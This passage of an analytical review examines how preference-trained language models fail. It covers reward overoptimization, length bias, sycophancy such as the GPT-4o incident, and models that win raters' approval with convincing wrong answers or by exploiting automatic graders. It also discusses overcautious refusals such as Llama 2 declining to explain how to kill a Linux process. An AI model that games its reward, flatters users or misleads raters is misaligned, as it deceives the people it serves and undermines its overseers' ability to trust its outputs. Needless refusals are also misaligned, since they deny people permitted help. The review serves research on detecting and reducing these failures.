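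Both surveys on DPO recommend a remedy by Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), who update the reference model during training. According to Liu and colleagues, this prevents "excessive divergence." According to Xiao and colleagues, it allows "safe and continuous policy deviation." Both can be true, because the policy may stay close to the latest reference model while moving far from the original one. An idealized case shows how far. Suppose each round of training reaches the best policy for the same preferences, and this policy then becomes the next reference model. After $k$ rounds the policy is

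$$\pi_k(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{k}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

This is the policy that one round would produce with $\beta$ divided by $k$. Four rounds at $\beta = 0.4$ are equivalent to one round at $\beta = 0.1$, so the updates weaken the original restraint. The actual method uses gradual or periodic updates and may well work better, but neither survey reports a result that shows whether it does.

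Raheja and Pochhi give the most detail. They cite the 2024 experiments by Rafailov and colleagues and write that "DPO exhibits identical overoptimization patterns despite lacking an explicit reward model," and that these patterns appear even before the end of the first pass through the data. The experiments support the claim about timing, but "identical" is too strong. Rafailov and colleagues measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts, not by a gold reward, and their largest model showed little or no decline with IPO, one of the direct methods they tested.

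Raheja and Pochhi also present the results of Gao and colleagues as a theorem about "true reward," although these are curves fitted to a gold model's scores. For reinforcement learning, the survey gives the formula

$$R_{\text{gold}} = d_0 + d_1\sqrt{\text{KL}} - d_2\,\text{KL}$$

Gao and colleagues fitted this shape to best-of-n sampling, and it falls too quickly after the peak for reinforcement learning. At twice the peak's distance, this curve has lost the entire gain, while the curve they fitted to reinforcement learning still has 61 percent of its peak gain. The mistake matters less for DPO, since Rafailov and colleagues found that both shapes fit their results about equally well.

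The survey's practical conclusions are less developed than its mathematics. A summary table gives "proxy reward error" as the cause of overoptimization and lists early stopping and KL regularization as remedies, but omits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as early stopping. The guide for practitioners covers eight situations, such as limited computing power and concern about wordy replies, but not overoptimization.

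The same table shows another risk of matching each failure with a fix. In their introduction, Raheja and Pochhi blame mode collapse, in which a model's outputs lose their variety, on "overly strong KL penalties," but in the table they blame it on weak regularization and recommend a stronger penalty. A developer with this problem would get opposite advice from the two passages.

### Length bias as the reason for a new loss

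Surveys of algorithms often introduce a failure as the reason for the method that follows. Xiao and colleagues do this in their section on reward hacking. They explain that a policy can earn more reward by writing longer and longer replies, which may contain invented content, and then describe several methods that address the problem. One is R-DPO, which Park and colleagues (2024) created by adding a length term to DPO. If $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ stand for the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected replies, the loss that Xiao and colleagues print is

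$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w-\hat r_l-\alpha\,(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)$$

Here $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ are the lengths of the two replies, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the length term.

The minus sign before the length term appears to be a mistake. Suppose raters prefer the longer of two replies 60 percent of the time, the difference is 100 tokens, $\alpha$ is 0.002 and $\beta$ is 0.1. If the reference model finds both replies equally likely, a policy that minimizes the loss on this pair behaves as follows:

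| Length term | Odds of the longer reply against the shorter |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary DPO) | 58 to 1 |
| With the minus sign, as printed | 426 to 1 |
| With a plus sign | 8 to 1 |

With a positive $\alpha$, the printed loss would make the policy favor long replies even more. A plus sign would produce the penalty that Xiao and colleagues describe in their text.

Apart from this slip, Xiao and colleagues name R-DPO, explain how it changes the loss and place it among the other variants. They say much less about the failure, and don't report how much longer the replies became, whether people thought them worse, or how much R-DPO helped.

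The cause of length bias also affects what a fix can achieve. Raheja and Pochhi write that both human annotators and reward models prefer longer replies, even when quality is equal, but their summary table gives only "reward model bias" as the cause. If the raters favor length, the new loss has to override their choices, and a term that only counts tokens can't distinguish padding from useful detail. Among the length-control methods Xiao and colleagues describe, only LIFT-DPO changes the judgments. It adds length limits to the instructions and rejects previously chosen replies that exceed those limits.

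Liu and colleagues tested R-DPO and SimPO, another method that adjusts for length, alongside seven other methods. They trained four models with each method and compared the models' accuracy on six benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and following instructions. They didn't report reply lengths or people's preferences, so we can't tell from the results whether either method solved the problem that motivated it. One of the models, Mistral-7B-Instruct, had an average score of 34.2 with both R-DPO and ordinary DPO. Its average before this training was 34.9, and all nine methods lowered it.

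Correcting for length didn't stop overoptimization in the experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, so even perfect control of length wouldn't be enough to prevent it. These surveys probably give length so much attention because it is easy to include in a loss. A program can count tokens more easily than it can detect flattery or a convincing mistake.

### Sycophancy and misled raters

Raheja and Pochhi mention neither sycophancy nor the misleading of raters. Liu and colleagues don't discuss sycophancy in their chapters on methods, benchmarks and applications. Xiao and colleagues don't use the word "sycophancy" in their main text, but they mention a related remedy in their chapter on applications, in a passage on AI agents that work with people. The method trains a model to check evidence and correct mistakes, so that it doesn't passively go along with human errors. Someone looking for research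 on sycophancy could easily miss it there.

Xiao and colleagues remark that AI models are beginning to surpass people's ability to evaluate them, which is the closest they come to discussing misled raters. They treat this as a limit on the quality and size of datasets and don't discuss whether training teaches models to exploit it.

Liu and colleagues mention misleading content when they explain that some preferences are much stronger than others. In their example, raters reject the reply with harmful or misleading content. Raters who are successfully misled, however, choose such a reply. Liu and colleagues also describe methods that give more weight to pairs with a large difference in quality. If raters strongly preferred a convincing wrong answer, such a method could reinforce the mistake more than ordinary DPO would.

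In their chapter on datasets, Xiao and colleagues call human-labelled datasets the "gold standard" for alignment. Their first example is HH-RLHF, where Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's beliefs helped predict which reply raters preferred. Human labels may still be the best available evidence of what people want, but a developer choosing a dataset would benefit from knowing about this tendency.

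Replacing the raters with an AI judge raises similar questions. In a method by Yuan and colleagues (2024), a model scores its own replies and then trains on the results. Xiao and colleagues list the scoring criteria as relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Correctness isn't on the list, so a clear, expert-sounding wrong answer could score well unless the judge counts accuracy as part of usefulness or expertise.

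Lu and colleagues survey alignment in general, which gives them more natural places to discuss these failures. In their chapter on objectives, they warn that helpfulness can conflict with honesty, because training for user satisfaction may encourage a model to go beyond what it has learned. They also introduce scalable oversight, research on supervising AI systems that may exceed human abilities. Neither passage is about a particular algorithm, which helps explain why surveys of DPO variants leave such matters out.

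### Whether a catalog of algorithms should assess the human signal

A survey of alignment algorithms can reasonably take the preference data as given. A developer who already has a dataset and is choosing between DPO and IPO needs to know how stable each method is, how much compute it needs and how it uses the data. If raters approved a wrong answer, both methods will train on the same wrong label, and neither loss has the information to correct it. For a fixed dataset, a short warning and a reference to research on raters would be enough.

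This defense doesn't apply to overoptimization, which depends on the training method and how long the developer uses it. It also doesn't fully apply to sycophancy, because a smaller $\beta$ can turn a modest preference for agreement into a frequent behavior. Advice in a survey on how to set $\beta$ therefore already affects sycophancy.

The choice of algorithm can also influence who provides the feedback. Raheja and Pochhi recommend considering what feedback is available, and they note that Kahneman-Tversky Optimization needs only "good" or "bad" labels. Williams and colleagues trained their manipulative chatbot on ratings of this kind from simulated users. A developer who chooses the algorithm because user ratings are cheap to collect may be choosing less reliable judges, although the algorithm itself didn't create the incentive to manipulate.

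The defense is weakest when a survey recommends a method for general use. Raheja and Pochhi cite a study by Ivison and colleagues (2024) in which better preference data improved results by 8 percent, while using PPO instead of DPO improved them by 2.5 percent. They write that "the field may be optimizing the wrong variable." Yet they recommend SimPO as the default for most practitioners with "reasonable preference data," and their guide doesn't explain how to tell whether the data are reasonable.

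## Lambert's RLHF Book

Surveys of algorithms compare training methods, but developers also have to notice when training has gone wrong. Lambert (2025) writes about this from experience in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook better known as the *RLHF Book*. He is the first author of the paper on Tülu 3, one of the models in which Yang and colleagues traced sycophancy across training stages.

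Lambert posted the book in April 2025 and still revises it online. Most of the details below come from the edition of 11 September 2026, and a few come from an earlier, undated text of chapter 14, on overoptimization. Of the two, only the 2026 edition includes the GPT-4o incident and the passage attributing sycophancy to preference data. Lambert also teaches a course based on the book. *Lecture 9*, subtitled "Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation," covers chapter 14 and an appendix on style. According to a published outline, *Lecture 9 plan — Over-Optimization and Regularization*, the lecture's present scope dates to July 2026.

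### Runs that look healthy

Lambert describes a pattern in which the training reward keeps climbing while downstream evaluations, which test the model on the tasks people want it for, peak and then decline. He attributes the late gains in reward to parts of the reward model that don't correspond to real use.

The chapter cites Gao and colleagues without reproducing their curves, but the lecture shows them and explains the experiment. Lambert tells students that a gold model stood in for people, gives the sizes of the models, and explains that larger proxies declined later and more gently. He adds that reinforcement learning used about ten times as much KL divergence as best-of-n sampling. Casper and colleagues and Kaufmann and colleagues report none of this. Lambert also points out that the gold model is itself a proxy, but nobody has shown his claim that real models diverge only "slightly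 differently."

A second experiment, by Bai and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, is closer to something a developer could do routinely, because it doesn't require knowing the true reward. They split their preference data in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half. Then they trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with both. According to the earlier text of Lambert's chapter, gains on the reward model used for training stopped carrying over to the other after about 150,000 training samples.

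The lecture's advice on remedies is less reliable than its description of the problem. Lambert suggests larger policies, but these clearly helped only in the DPO experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, not in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. He also lists best-of-n sampling because it uses far less KL divergence than reinforcement learning, but the two methods peak at such different divergences that a lower figure doesn't mean less overoptimization. He calls the KL penalty the main way to control overoptimization in practice, but doesn't mention in this lecture that Gao and colleagues found it no better than stopping early.

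Lambert summarizes the lecture by saying that "Optimizing a proxy hard enough always breaks it." This is a good working assumption for a developer, but "always" is too strong. For instance, the true reward never falls with the kind of random noise that Gao and colleagues considered.

### A problem of measurement or of generalization

Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. A model that overfits gets better on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same task. A model that overoptimizes gets better at earning reward, even on data held back from training, but the reward doesn't match the developer's goal. He concludes that overoptimization "isn't a generalization problem, but a measurement/metric problem," and in the book he writes that the metric "was never quite right."

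This correction is useful to anyone who watches only the policy. A developer who suspected overfitting might test the policy on new prompts, see the reward rise there too, and mistakenly conclude that there was no problem.

But the claim doesn't fit the reward model in the lecture's main example. Gao and colleagues treated the gold model's labels as correct by definition, so their proxies learned from comparisons with no wrong labels, yet the gold reward still fell. The proxies had failed to generalize from correct labels to the policy's unfamiliar outputs. Casper and colleagues list this failure as a fundamental problem, separate from the hacking of imperfect rewards.

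The Anthropic experiment is also hard to reconcile with the claim. It trained two reward models on different halves of the same dataset, so both were meant to measure the same preferences. When a policy's score rises on one model but not the other, the policy is most likely exploiting errors specific to the first. This closely resembles Lambert's own definition of overfitting, in which the two scores measure the same task on different data.

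Other parts of Lambert's material do account for generalization. Following a 2023 talk by John Schulman, one of Gao's coauthors, he names three sources of error: the reward model can't fit the preferences perfectly, it overfits its training data, or the policy trains too hard against it. Chapter 15 of the book opens by defining overoptimization in terms of worse performance on data unlike the training data. Lambert could reply that a reward model that generalizes badly is a bad metric. The claim would then be true, but it would cover two faults that need different remedies.

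The jacket example shows the difference. Suppose raters consistently choose the reply that confirms the wrong price of 96 dollars. A reward model that favors this reply has correctly learned their mistaken judgments. Now suppose raters always choose the correction, but in most of the training data the better reply also showed more working. The reward model may then overrate the wrong reply for its tidy arithmetic, although no rater preferred it.

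A developer could look for the difference by scoring the policy in three ways as training continues:

| Fault | Reward used in training | New judgments from the same kind of raters | Careful check against the real goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model generalizes wrongly | Rises | Fall | Falls |
| The raters' judgments miss the goal | Rises | Rise | Falls |

The new judgments should come from people comparing the policy's latest outputs. A second reward model is cheaper, but it may share the first one's errors. A reward model that generalizes wrongly needs retraining on new comparisons, but fixing bad judgments means changing who judges, what they see or what they are asked. A team that took Lambert's claim literally might spend its money on better raters when it needed newer data.

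### Sycophancy and misled raters

Lambert includes sycophancy among the signs of an overoptimized model, along with stock phrases, hedging and constant apologies. Citing Sharma and colleagues, he blames preference data that give too much weight to supportive and confident replies and too little to accurate ones, a bias that training then amplifies. His explanation agrees with the later theory of Shapira and colleagues, but he gives no effect size in the lecture. The book's bibliography omits the study by Perez and colleagues, who found sycophancy even in models without RLHF.

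Lambert opens the lecture with the GPT-4o incident, in which a user told the model that they felt like both a god and a prophet, and it called this "incredibly powerful." He praises OpenAI's account for its candor and concludes from it that the reward based on users' ratings overpowered the main rewards. His own intuition is that reinforcement learning always improves whichever objective is easiest to move. OpenAI was less definite, blaming the update's combined changes rather than the ratings alone.

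This example supports the measurement claim better than Lambert's others do. Users in the trial seemed to like the update, so a reward model that predicted their ratings perfectly would probably have scored it highly too. But the incident also exposes a problem with his definition of overoptimization, in which the true goal is "actual user satisfaction," because many of these users were satisfied. To call the update a failure, a developer needs another standard, such as whether people would still approve of a reply once they knew the facts.

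The choice of standard affects which remedies look promising. In the earlier text of the chapter, Lambert suggests that learning from users' behavior, such as asking for a new reply or closing the tab, might help developers narrow the gap between what paid raters choose and what users want. He warns that this could make training less stable. It could also make flattery worse, because users who enjoy flattery have no reason to close the tab.

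Lecture 9 contains no experiment on the misleading of raters. Its closest example is an answer that sounds confident and scores well without being more helpful. Lambert also mentions current models that exploit graders and test programs instead of solving the task, but these are mostly automatic checks, not people. The *Lecture 9 plan* comes closer, though it describes itself as a version "in Nathan's voice" and so may not be in his own words. Its notes on regularization list "reasoning that reads well with wrong answers" as a sign of a broken model, along with repeated text and sudden changes of language. A KL penalty can restrain all three, but persuasive wrong reasoning may continue to win raters' approval, unlike repeated text, which is obvious to any rater.

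Two years after Wen and colleagues published the main experiment on whether RLHF makes raters approve more wrong answers, the book's bibliography doesn't include it. The book may still discuss the problem in its chapters on preference data.

### Does RLHF deserve its reputation?

Lambert defends RLHF against two complaints that were common around 2023. One was that "too much RLHF" made chatbots refuse harmless requests. When a user asked Llama 2's chat model how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program), it replied that harming processes or other living beings was unethical. The other complaint was that RLHF was "just style transfer," meaning that it changed how a model presents its answers but not what it knows or can do.

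Lambert argues that critics blamed RLHF for refusals that came from developers' choices. Developers decided how cautious the training data should be and wrote the system prompts, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. Refusals became less common as developers narrowed the harms they guarded against, even though they kept using RLHF. This is a good argument that RLHF is not enough on its own to make models overcautious. It doesn't apply to overoptimization, which Gao and colleagues produced with labels that were correct by definition.

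Lambert argues that presentation has value in itself, because a well-organized answer is easier to read and use. He compares three open models' answers to 16 prompts before and after preference training, and finds that the later answers keep the same facts but replace unbroken prose with definitions, headings and lists. He adds that preference training also improves skills. Tülu 3 performed better at mathematics, coding and following instructions after preference training than after finetuning alone, and the developers of OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 reported similar gains.

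Lambert also gives evidence on the other side. Alibaba's Qwen team wrote in 2023 that DPO improved its model in human preference tests but made its benchmark results worse. In 2024, the Direct Nash Optimization paper reported that a model with 7 billion parameters had beaten GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI model judges the answers, but Lambert says this didn't hold up in real use. In April 2025, Meta advertised that Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on Chatbot Arena, but the ranked model was an experimental version that wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The released version later placed far lower. Lambert concludes that failures of style gave RLHF its bad reputation, but that developers who use the same tools carefully now depend on them.

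The evidence counters the claim that RLHF changes only style, but with some reservations. Lambert helped develop two of the three models, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. All three results also come from DPO, which he counts as RLHF but Casper and colleagues' definition would exclude.

A critic could accept all of this and still object that Lambert has answered the easier criticism. A program can check answers in mathematics and coding, so gains there are real whatever the raters thought. The more serious criticism concerns questions whose answers a program can't check, where a reply can earn approval because it flatters the user or hides its mistakes. Better mathematics scores are weak evidence about how often that happens.

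Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy in the three model families Lambert cites. During preference training, Tülu 3 came to agree more with users' opinions, but its sycophancy score on the pushback test fell. A training stage can therefore make a model more capable and, by one measure, more sycophantic. The study also partly supports Lambert, because preference training lowered or left unchanged more of the scores than it raised.

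His argument about style has a related weakness. He writes that if RLHF makes models more fun to use, "that is delivered value," but he treats Meta's experimental version on Chatbot Arena as gaming, even though voters evidently enjoyed it too. He needs a way to tell a style that helps people from one that only wins their votes. He praises a model whose longer answers helped raters, but he doesn't explain how a developer would determine in general whether longer answers help.

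### Engineering detail and candor

The four reporting questions get better answers for overoptimization than for the other two failures:

| Failure | Primary study cited? | Design and size of effect? | Placement | Conclusion drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overoptimization | Yes, Gao and colleagues | Design in the lecture; few figures | A chapter of its own | Unavoidable, but developers can control it |
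| Sycophancy | Yes, Sharma and colleagues | Neither, but the GPT-4o case in some detail | Symptoms of overoptimization, and misalignment | Preference data are to blame |
| Misleading of raters | Not Wen and colleagues | Neither in the lecture | No place of its own in the lecture | None in the lecture |

The chapter mixes the two framings more openly than most surveys do. Lambert calls overoptimization "fundamental and unavoidable," as strong a claim about limits as any by Casper and colleagues, and then discusses ways to reduce it. His reason is that RLHF uses a learned reward, whereas traditional reinforcement learning uses rewards meant to describe the task completely. The contrast is weaker than he suggests, because agents also exploit hand-written rewards, and he himself notes that models now exploit automatic graders. The limit seems to apply to any imperfect reward that a developer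 optimizes hard enough.

Lambert names models that failed and reports what their developers gave up, which makes his book more candid in this respect than a list of limitations. The OLMo 3 team, for instance, released a version with higher scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning instead of the one that did best on chat tests judged by AI. Casper and colleagues describe few tradeoffs that concretely. Knowing which version a team rejected, and why, helps a reader judge how serious a problem is more than the label "fundamental" does.

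But engineers can give such detail only about failures they have noticed. Overlong answers, absurd refusals and falling benchmark scores are easy to see. A wrong answer that convinces raters raises the reward and may also raise the results of human evaluations, so engineers see no failure to report. Casper and colleagues could include this failure in 2023, a year before anyone tested it on language models with human raters, because they argued from how RLHF works and didn't need evidence from a failed training run.

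## Do the failures show a limit of learning from human feedback?

Lambert calls overoptimization unavoidable and then explains how to control it, so he partly agrees both with people who see a limit in RLHF and with people who see an engineering problem. Many authors do the same, because "RLHF has limits" can mean any of three claims:

- Any imperfect proxy fails if a developer optimizes it hard enough.
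- Human approval is the wrong target for tasks that people can't judge.
- Developers use RLHF carelessly.

Overoptimization supports the claim about proxies. Gao and colleagues treated their labels as correct by definition, so poor judgment can't explain why the gold reward fell. The misleading of raters supports the claim about human approval. Sycophancy is relevant to both claims and to the claim about careless developers. A reward model may learn to favor agreement from cases where the user was right, then favor it even when the user is wrong, which is a fault in the proxy. A rater may share the user's mistake and so be unable to judge the reply. And OpenAI released the GPT-4o update without a test for sycophancy, which a more careful developer would have had. If carelessness explained all the failures, better practice would be enough to prevent them, and RLHF would have no limit of its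 own.

### Why nearly every proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimizing a proxy could make things worse. They call two reward functions hackable if some pair of policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, exists that the two rewards rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Here $J_1$ and $J_2$ are a policy's average scores under the two rewards. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks a worse result above a better one, as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does.

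The reversal comes back if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans the attic 99 percent of the time and otherwise cleans nothing, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The proxy gives the first robot 0.99 and the second 0, while the owner values them at 0.99 and 1. Because the owner values the two rooms equally and the proxy doesn't, cleaning the attic slightly less often is enough to reverse the ranking.

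Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Across all policies that can act at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one gives every policy the same score. Restricting the set to policies that come close to the highest proxy reward doesn't help. But with a finite set of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. The stricter result is the relevant one for language models, because they choose words with probabilities that training can adjust by small amounts.

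But the theorem doesn't measure the harm. In the example with the attic and the kitchen, the owner loses one hundredth of a room. The definition also counts behavior that the owner would love but the proxy would score badly, and training is unlikely to find such behavior. The researchers' example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They acknowledge both problems, suggest ignoring small reversals, and write that reward hacking has usually been avoidable in practice. Yet they conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized." Their theorem shows that the rewards are almost certainly hackable, but the claim that they can't be safely optimized needs evidence about how large the reversals are and whether training reaches them.

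A later definition is closer to what a developer worries about. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the outputs of a reference policy. Optimizing the proxy can break that correlation. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the definition, hacking occurs only if the policy that scores best on the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. If a policy's gold reward starts at 0, rises to 1 and then falls to 0.75, the proxy is hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, but the fall doesn't show hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense because the policy is still better than the model the developer started with. This less strict definition also makes positive results possible. *Repairing Reward Functions* proves that, under its assumptions, its method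 of correcting a reward with feedback rules out this kind of hacking.

### Optimizing an incomplete goal without end

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) studied how bad the outcome can get when a machine optimizes a proxy that includes only some of the qualities of the world a person cares about. In their model, these qualities compete for limited resources.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100, which represents users' limited attention. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. With a made-up starting point, optimization could go like this:

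| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system loses a little diversity and well-being but gains more in revenue and engagement. Later, each further gain brings a loss of diversity and well-being that outweighs it, until the true value is lower than it was at the start.

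The loss stops there because letting diversity or well-being fall below zero would free no more attention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no such limit. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or very bad, and at least one quality the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough. Then optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually brings the true value below any given level, whatever the algorithm.

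This theorem assumes that the machine raises the proxy as high as it can go. An RLHF run usually ends long before that. A KL penalty also stops the policy from reaching the maximum, because the best policy under the penalty keeps some probability on every reply that the reference model could give. A developer who stopped midway in the table would have gained 4 points, which is consistent with the theorem.

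It also assumes a proxy that never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who can switch the machine off or replace the proxy may avoid the loss. Each short period of optimization improves the true value if the proxy covers the qualities that matter most at that moment, the machine wastes no resources, and the world changes slowly relative to how fast the person reacts. RLHF with regular retraining of the reward model resembles this arrangement, so the paper supports careful RLHF as much as it warns against careless RLHF. But the person has to know which qualities matter most at each step, and they can't know this about a quality they can't assess.

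### Knowing when to stop

Developers can avoid the consequences of a theorem about unlimited optimization only if they can tell when to stop optimizing, and the reward model's accuracy is an unreliable guide to that. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues (2025) studied regret, the gap between a policy's true reward and the best achievable one. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) summarize the result in *Reward Bias Substitution*, writing that limiting the reward model's average error doesn't in general guarantee low regret.

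The odd reply used to explain Chaudhari and colleagues' analysis shows why. The reward model overrated that reply by 3 points, but the starting policy gave it so rarely that the average error was only 0.003. Yet under a weak KL penalty, the trained policy gave it almost every time, and its regret was nearly 2. A developer who insisted on an average error below 0.003 would rule out this mistake, but the reward model could overrate a reply ten times rarer by the same amount and still meet that limit, because the average error would be ten times smaller.

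*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Karwowski and colleagues, gives a rule for when to stop training that guarantees the true reward will not fall. It treats reward functions as directions in space and assumes that the developer knows the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops before any reward within that angle of the proxy would start to fall. This is often too cautious, because if training continued just past that point, almost certainly only one of the possible true rewards would fall, and most of the others would rise.

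Nobody knows the angle in advance for a chatbot, so a developer would have to estimate it from new human judgments. This is possible for a short summary but not for an answer that raters can't check.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers can also make the proxy harder to exploit. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the models' scores: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

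Suppose four models score a strange reply 1 and the fifth scores it 6, while all five score an ordinary reply 1.5. The strange reply ranks higher by average score, 2 to 1.5. Using the lowest score instead puts the ordinary reply ahead, 1.5 to 1. Subtracting half the variance between the models' scores from the average also puts it ahead, 1.5 to 0.

Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design, using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In one version they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters. With proxies of 44 million parameters, ensembles raised the final gold reward under best-of-n sampling by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and about 75 percent with noisy ones (the abstract gives 70 percent). The two cautious rules showed no overoptimization up to n = 12,500, but plain averaging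 did when labels were noisy.

Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, but they eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as strong, which greatly reduced performance. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty alone does no better than stopping training early.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, obtained less encouraging results with human preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, so that they could build ensembles of reward models with different pretraining. In a summarization task, they used best-of-n sampling to choose summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare these with the starting model's summaries. The chosen summaries won 85.3 percent of the time when selected using a single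 reward model, 87.3 percent using an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90 percent using an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately.

So ensembles helped, but every member of an ensemble could make the same mistake. When the researchers trained a chatbot for helpfulness, it came to write roughly 50 percent of its answers as lists, compared with about 8 percent in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Policies trained with the ensemble showed both habits, as did policies trained with its individual members. The researchers conclude that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. They think the members agree because all of them extrapolate in the same way to outputs far from the training data.

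In their evaluation, a judge trained on the same preference data as the reward models detected less hacking than a general-purpose language model did, so developers who rely on such a judge may miss some of it. Because both judges were AI models, the win rates don't show how much people would have preferred the results.

The two studies differ in their labels as well as their results. Coste and colleagues took their labels from a gold model and added random errors, which partly cancel out. Human preferences can contain the same error many times, and five reward models that learn those preferences accurately will all share it. An ensemble therefore works well against some faults in the proxy but doesn't help when raters approve of wrong answers. *UMM-RM* (2025), which reviews later work, notes that more complex ensembles generally take more compute to run.

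### Constraints and synthetic data

Another remedy limits the reward itself. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied systems that combine several reward models, each for a different aspect of quality. They found that correlations between the reward models strongly affect where each one stops being useful. Their method adjusts the weight of each reward model during training so that none goes beyond its useful range. They report that this improved evaluation performance, but their abstract gives no figure.

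*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with a single reward model. The developer first trains without a KL penalty, compares the proxy reward with a gold model's score, and notes the proxy reward $\theta$ at the peak. The next run then solves

$$\min_{\pi}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[r] = \theta$$

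The solution has the same form as the best policy under an ordinary KL penalty, with $\beta$ chosen so that the average reward equals $\theta$. With one reward model, the constraint can thus stop optimization at a good point but can't raise the peak quality. With several, it can also restrain one reward while the others continue to improve. In either case, the developer needs an independent measure of quality to locate the limit.

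Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, changed the training data. They turned labeled examples from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, such as that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They added a made-up user to each claim who agreed or disagreed with it, whether or not it was true. They then finetuned Google's Flan-PaLM models, which have 8 to 540 billion parameters, to give the correct answer whatever the user thought.

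Afterwards the models matched users' opinions 4.7 to 10.0 percent less often on questions about politics, philosophy and language research, none of which had appeared in the new data. The researchers also tested absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before the change, all the models tended to agree with a user who endorsed such a sum, although the larger ones nearly always rejected it when the user gave no opinion. After the change, the larger models were almost perfectly accurate, but the smallest got worse and agreed with every wrong sum.

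The researchers think the smallest model failed because it couldn't tell true claims from false ones. Before training, they had removed claims that a model answered wrongly, and when they skipped this step, the 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically. The method therefore teaches a model to act on what it has already learned. It does little for a question that neither the model nor the developer can answer. It also reduces agreement with opinions only modestly, so much of that agreement remains.

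Wei and colleagues also found that instruction tuning, which trains a model on example tasks and answers, made the smallest model repeat users' opinions 26 percent more often. This training didn't use human preferences as a reward. The study is therefore better evidence that developers can reduce sycophancy in general than that they can reduce the sycophancy RLHF adds. Shapira and colleagues have proposed a correction for the sycophancy RLHF adds, but they haven't tested it.

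### Whether removing one bias feeds another

Any of these remedies can succeed by the measure a researcher chose and fail by another. In one version of this problem, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution, a developer removes one bias from a reward and the policy then exploits a related bias more.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a public reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token in a reply. They used three strengths of penalty and four random seeds for each. The averages changed as follows:

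| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length of reply (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have thought the training had succeeded. Training without the length penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes in both. The researchers suggest that penalizing length discourages hedging, and that reward models favor confident replies.

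The experiment shows that penalizing length can make responses worse in other ways, but not that reducing one bias always strengthens another. It used one small model and one reward model. The researchers chose the size of the penalty rather than estimating how much the reward model overvalued length, so the penalty may have removed useful detail along with padding, which could explain part of the large drop in accuracy.

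In the training experiment, the length penalty had no statistically significant effect on sycophancy. The penalty could have favored endorsement because, in 14,375 replies by eight language models to Reddit posters whom other users had blamed, those that endorsed the poster were on average about 125 characters shorter than the rest.

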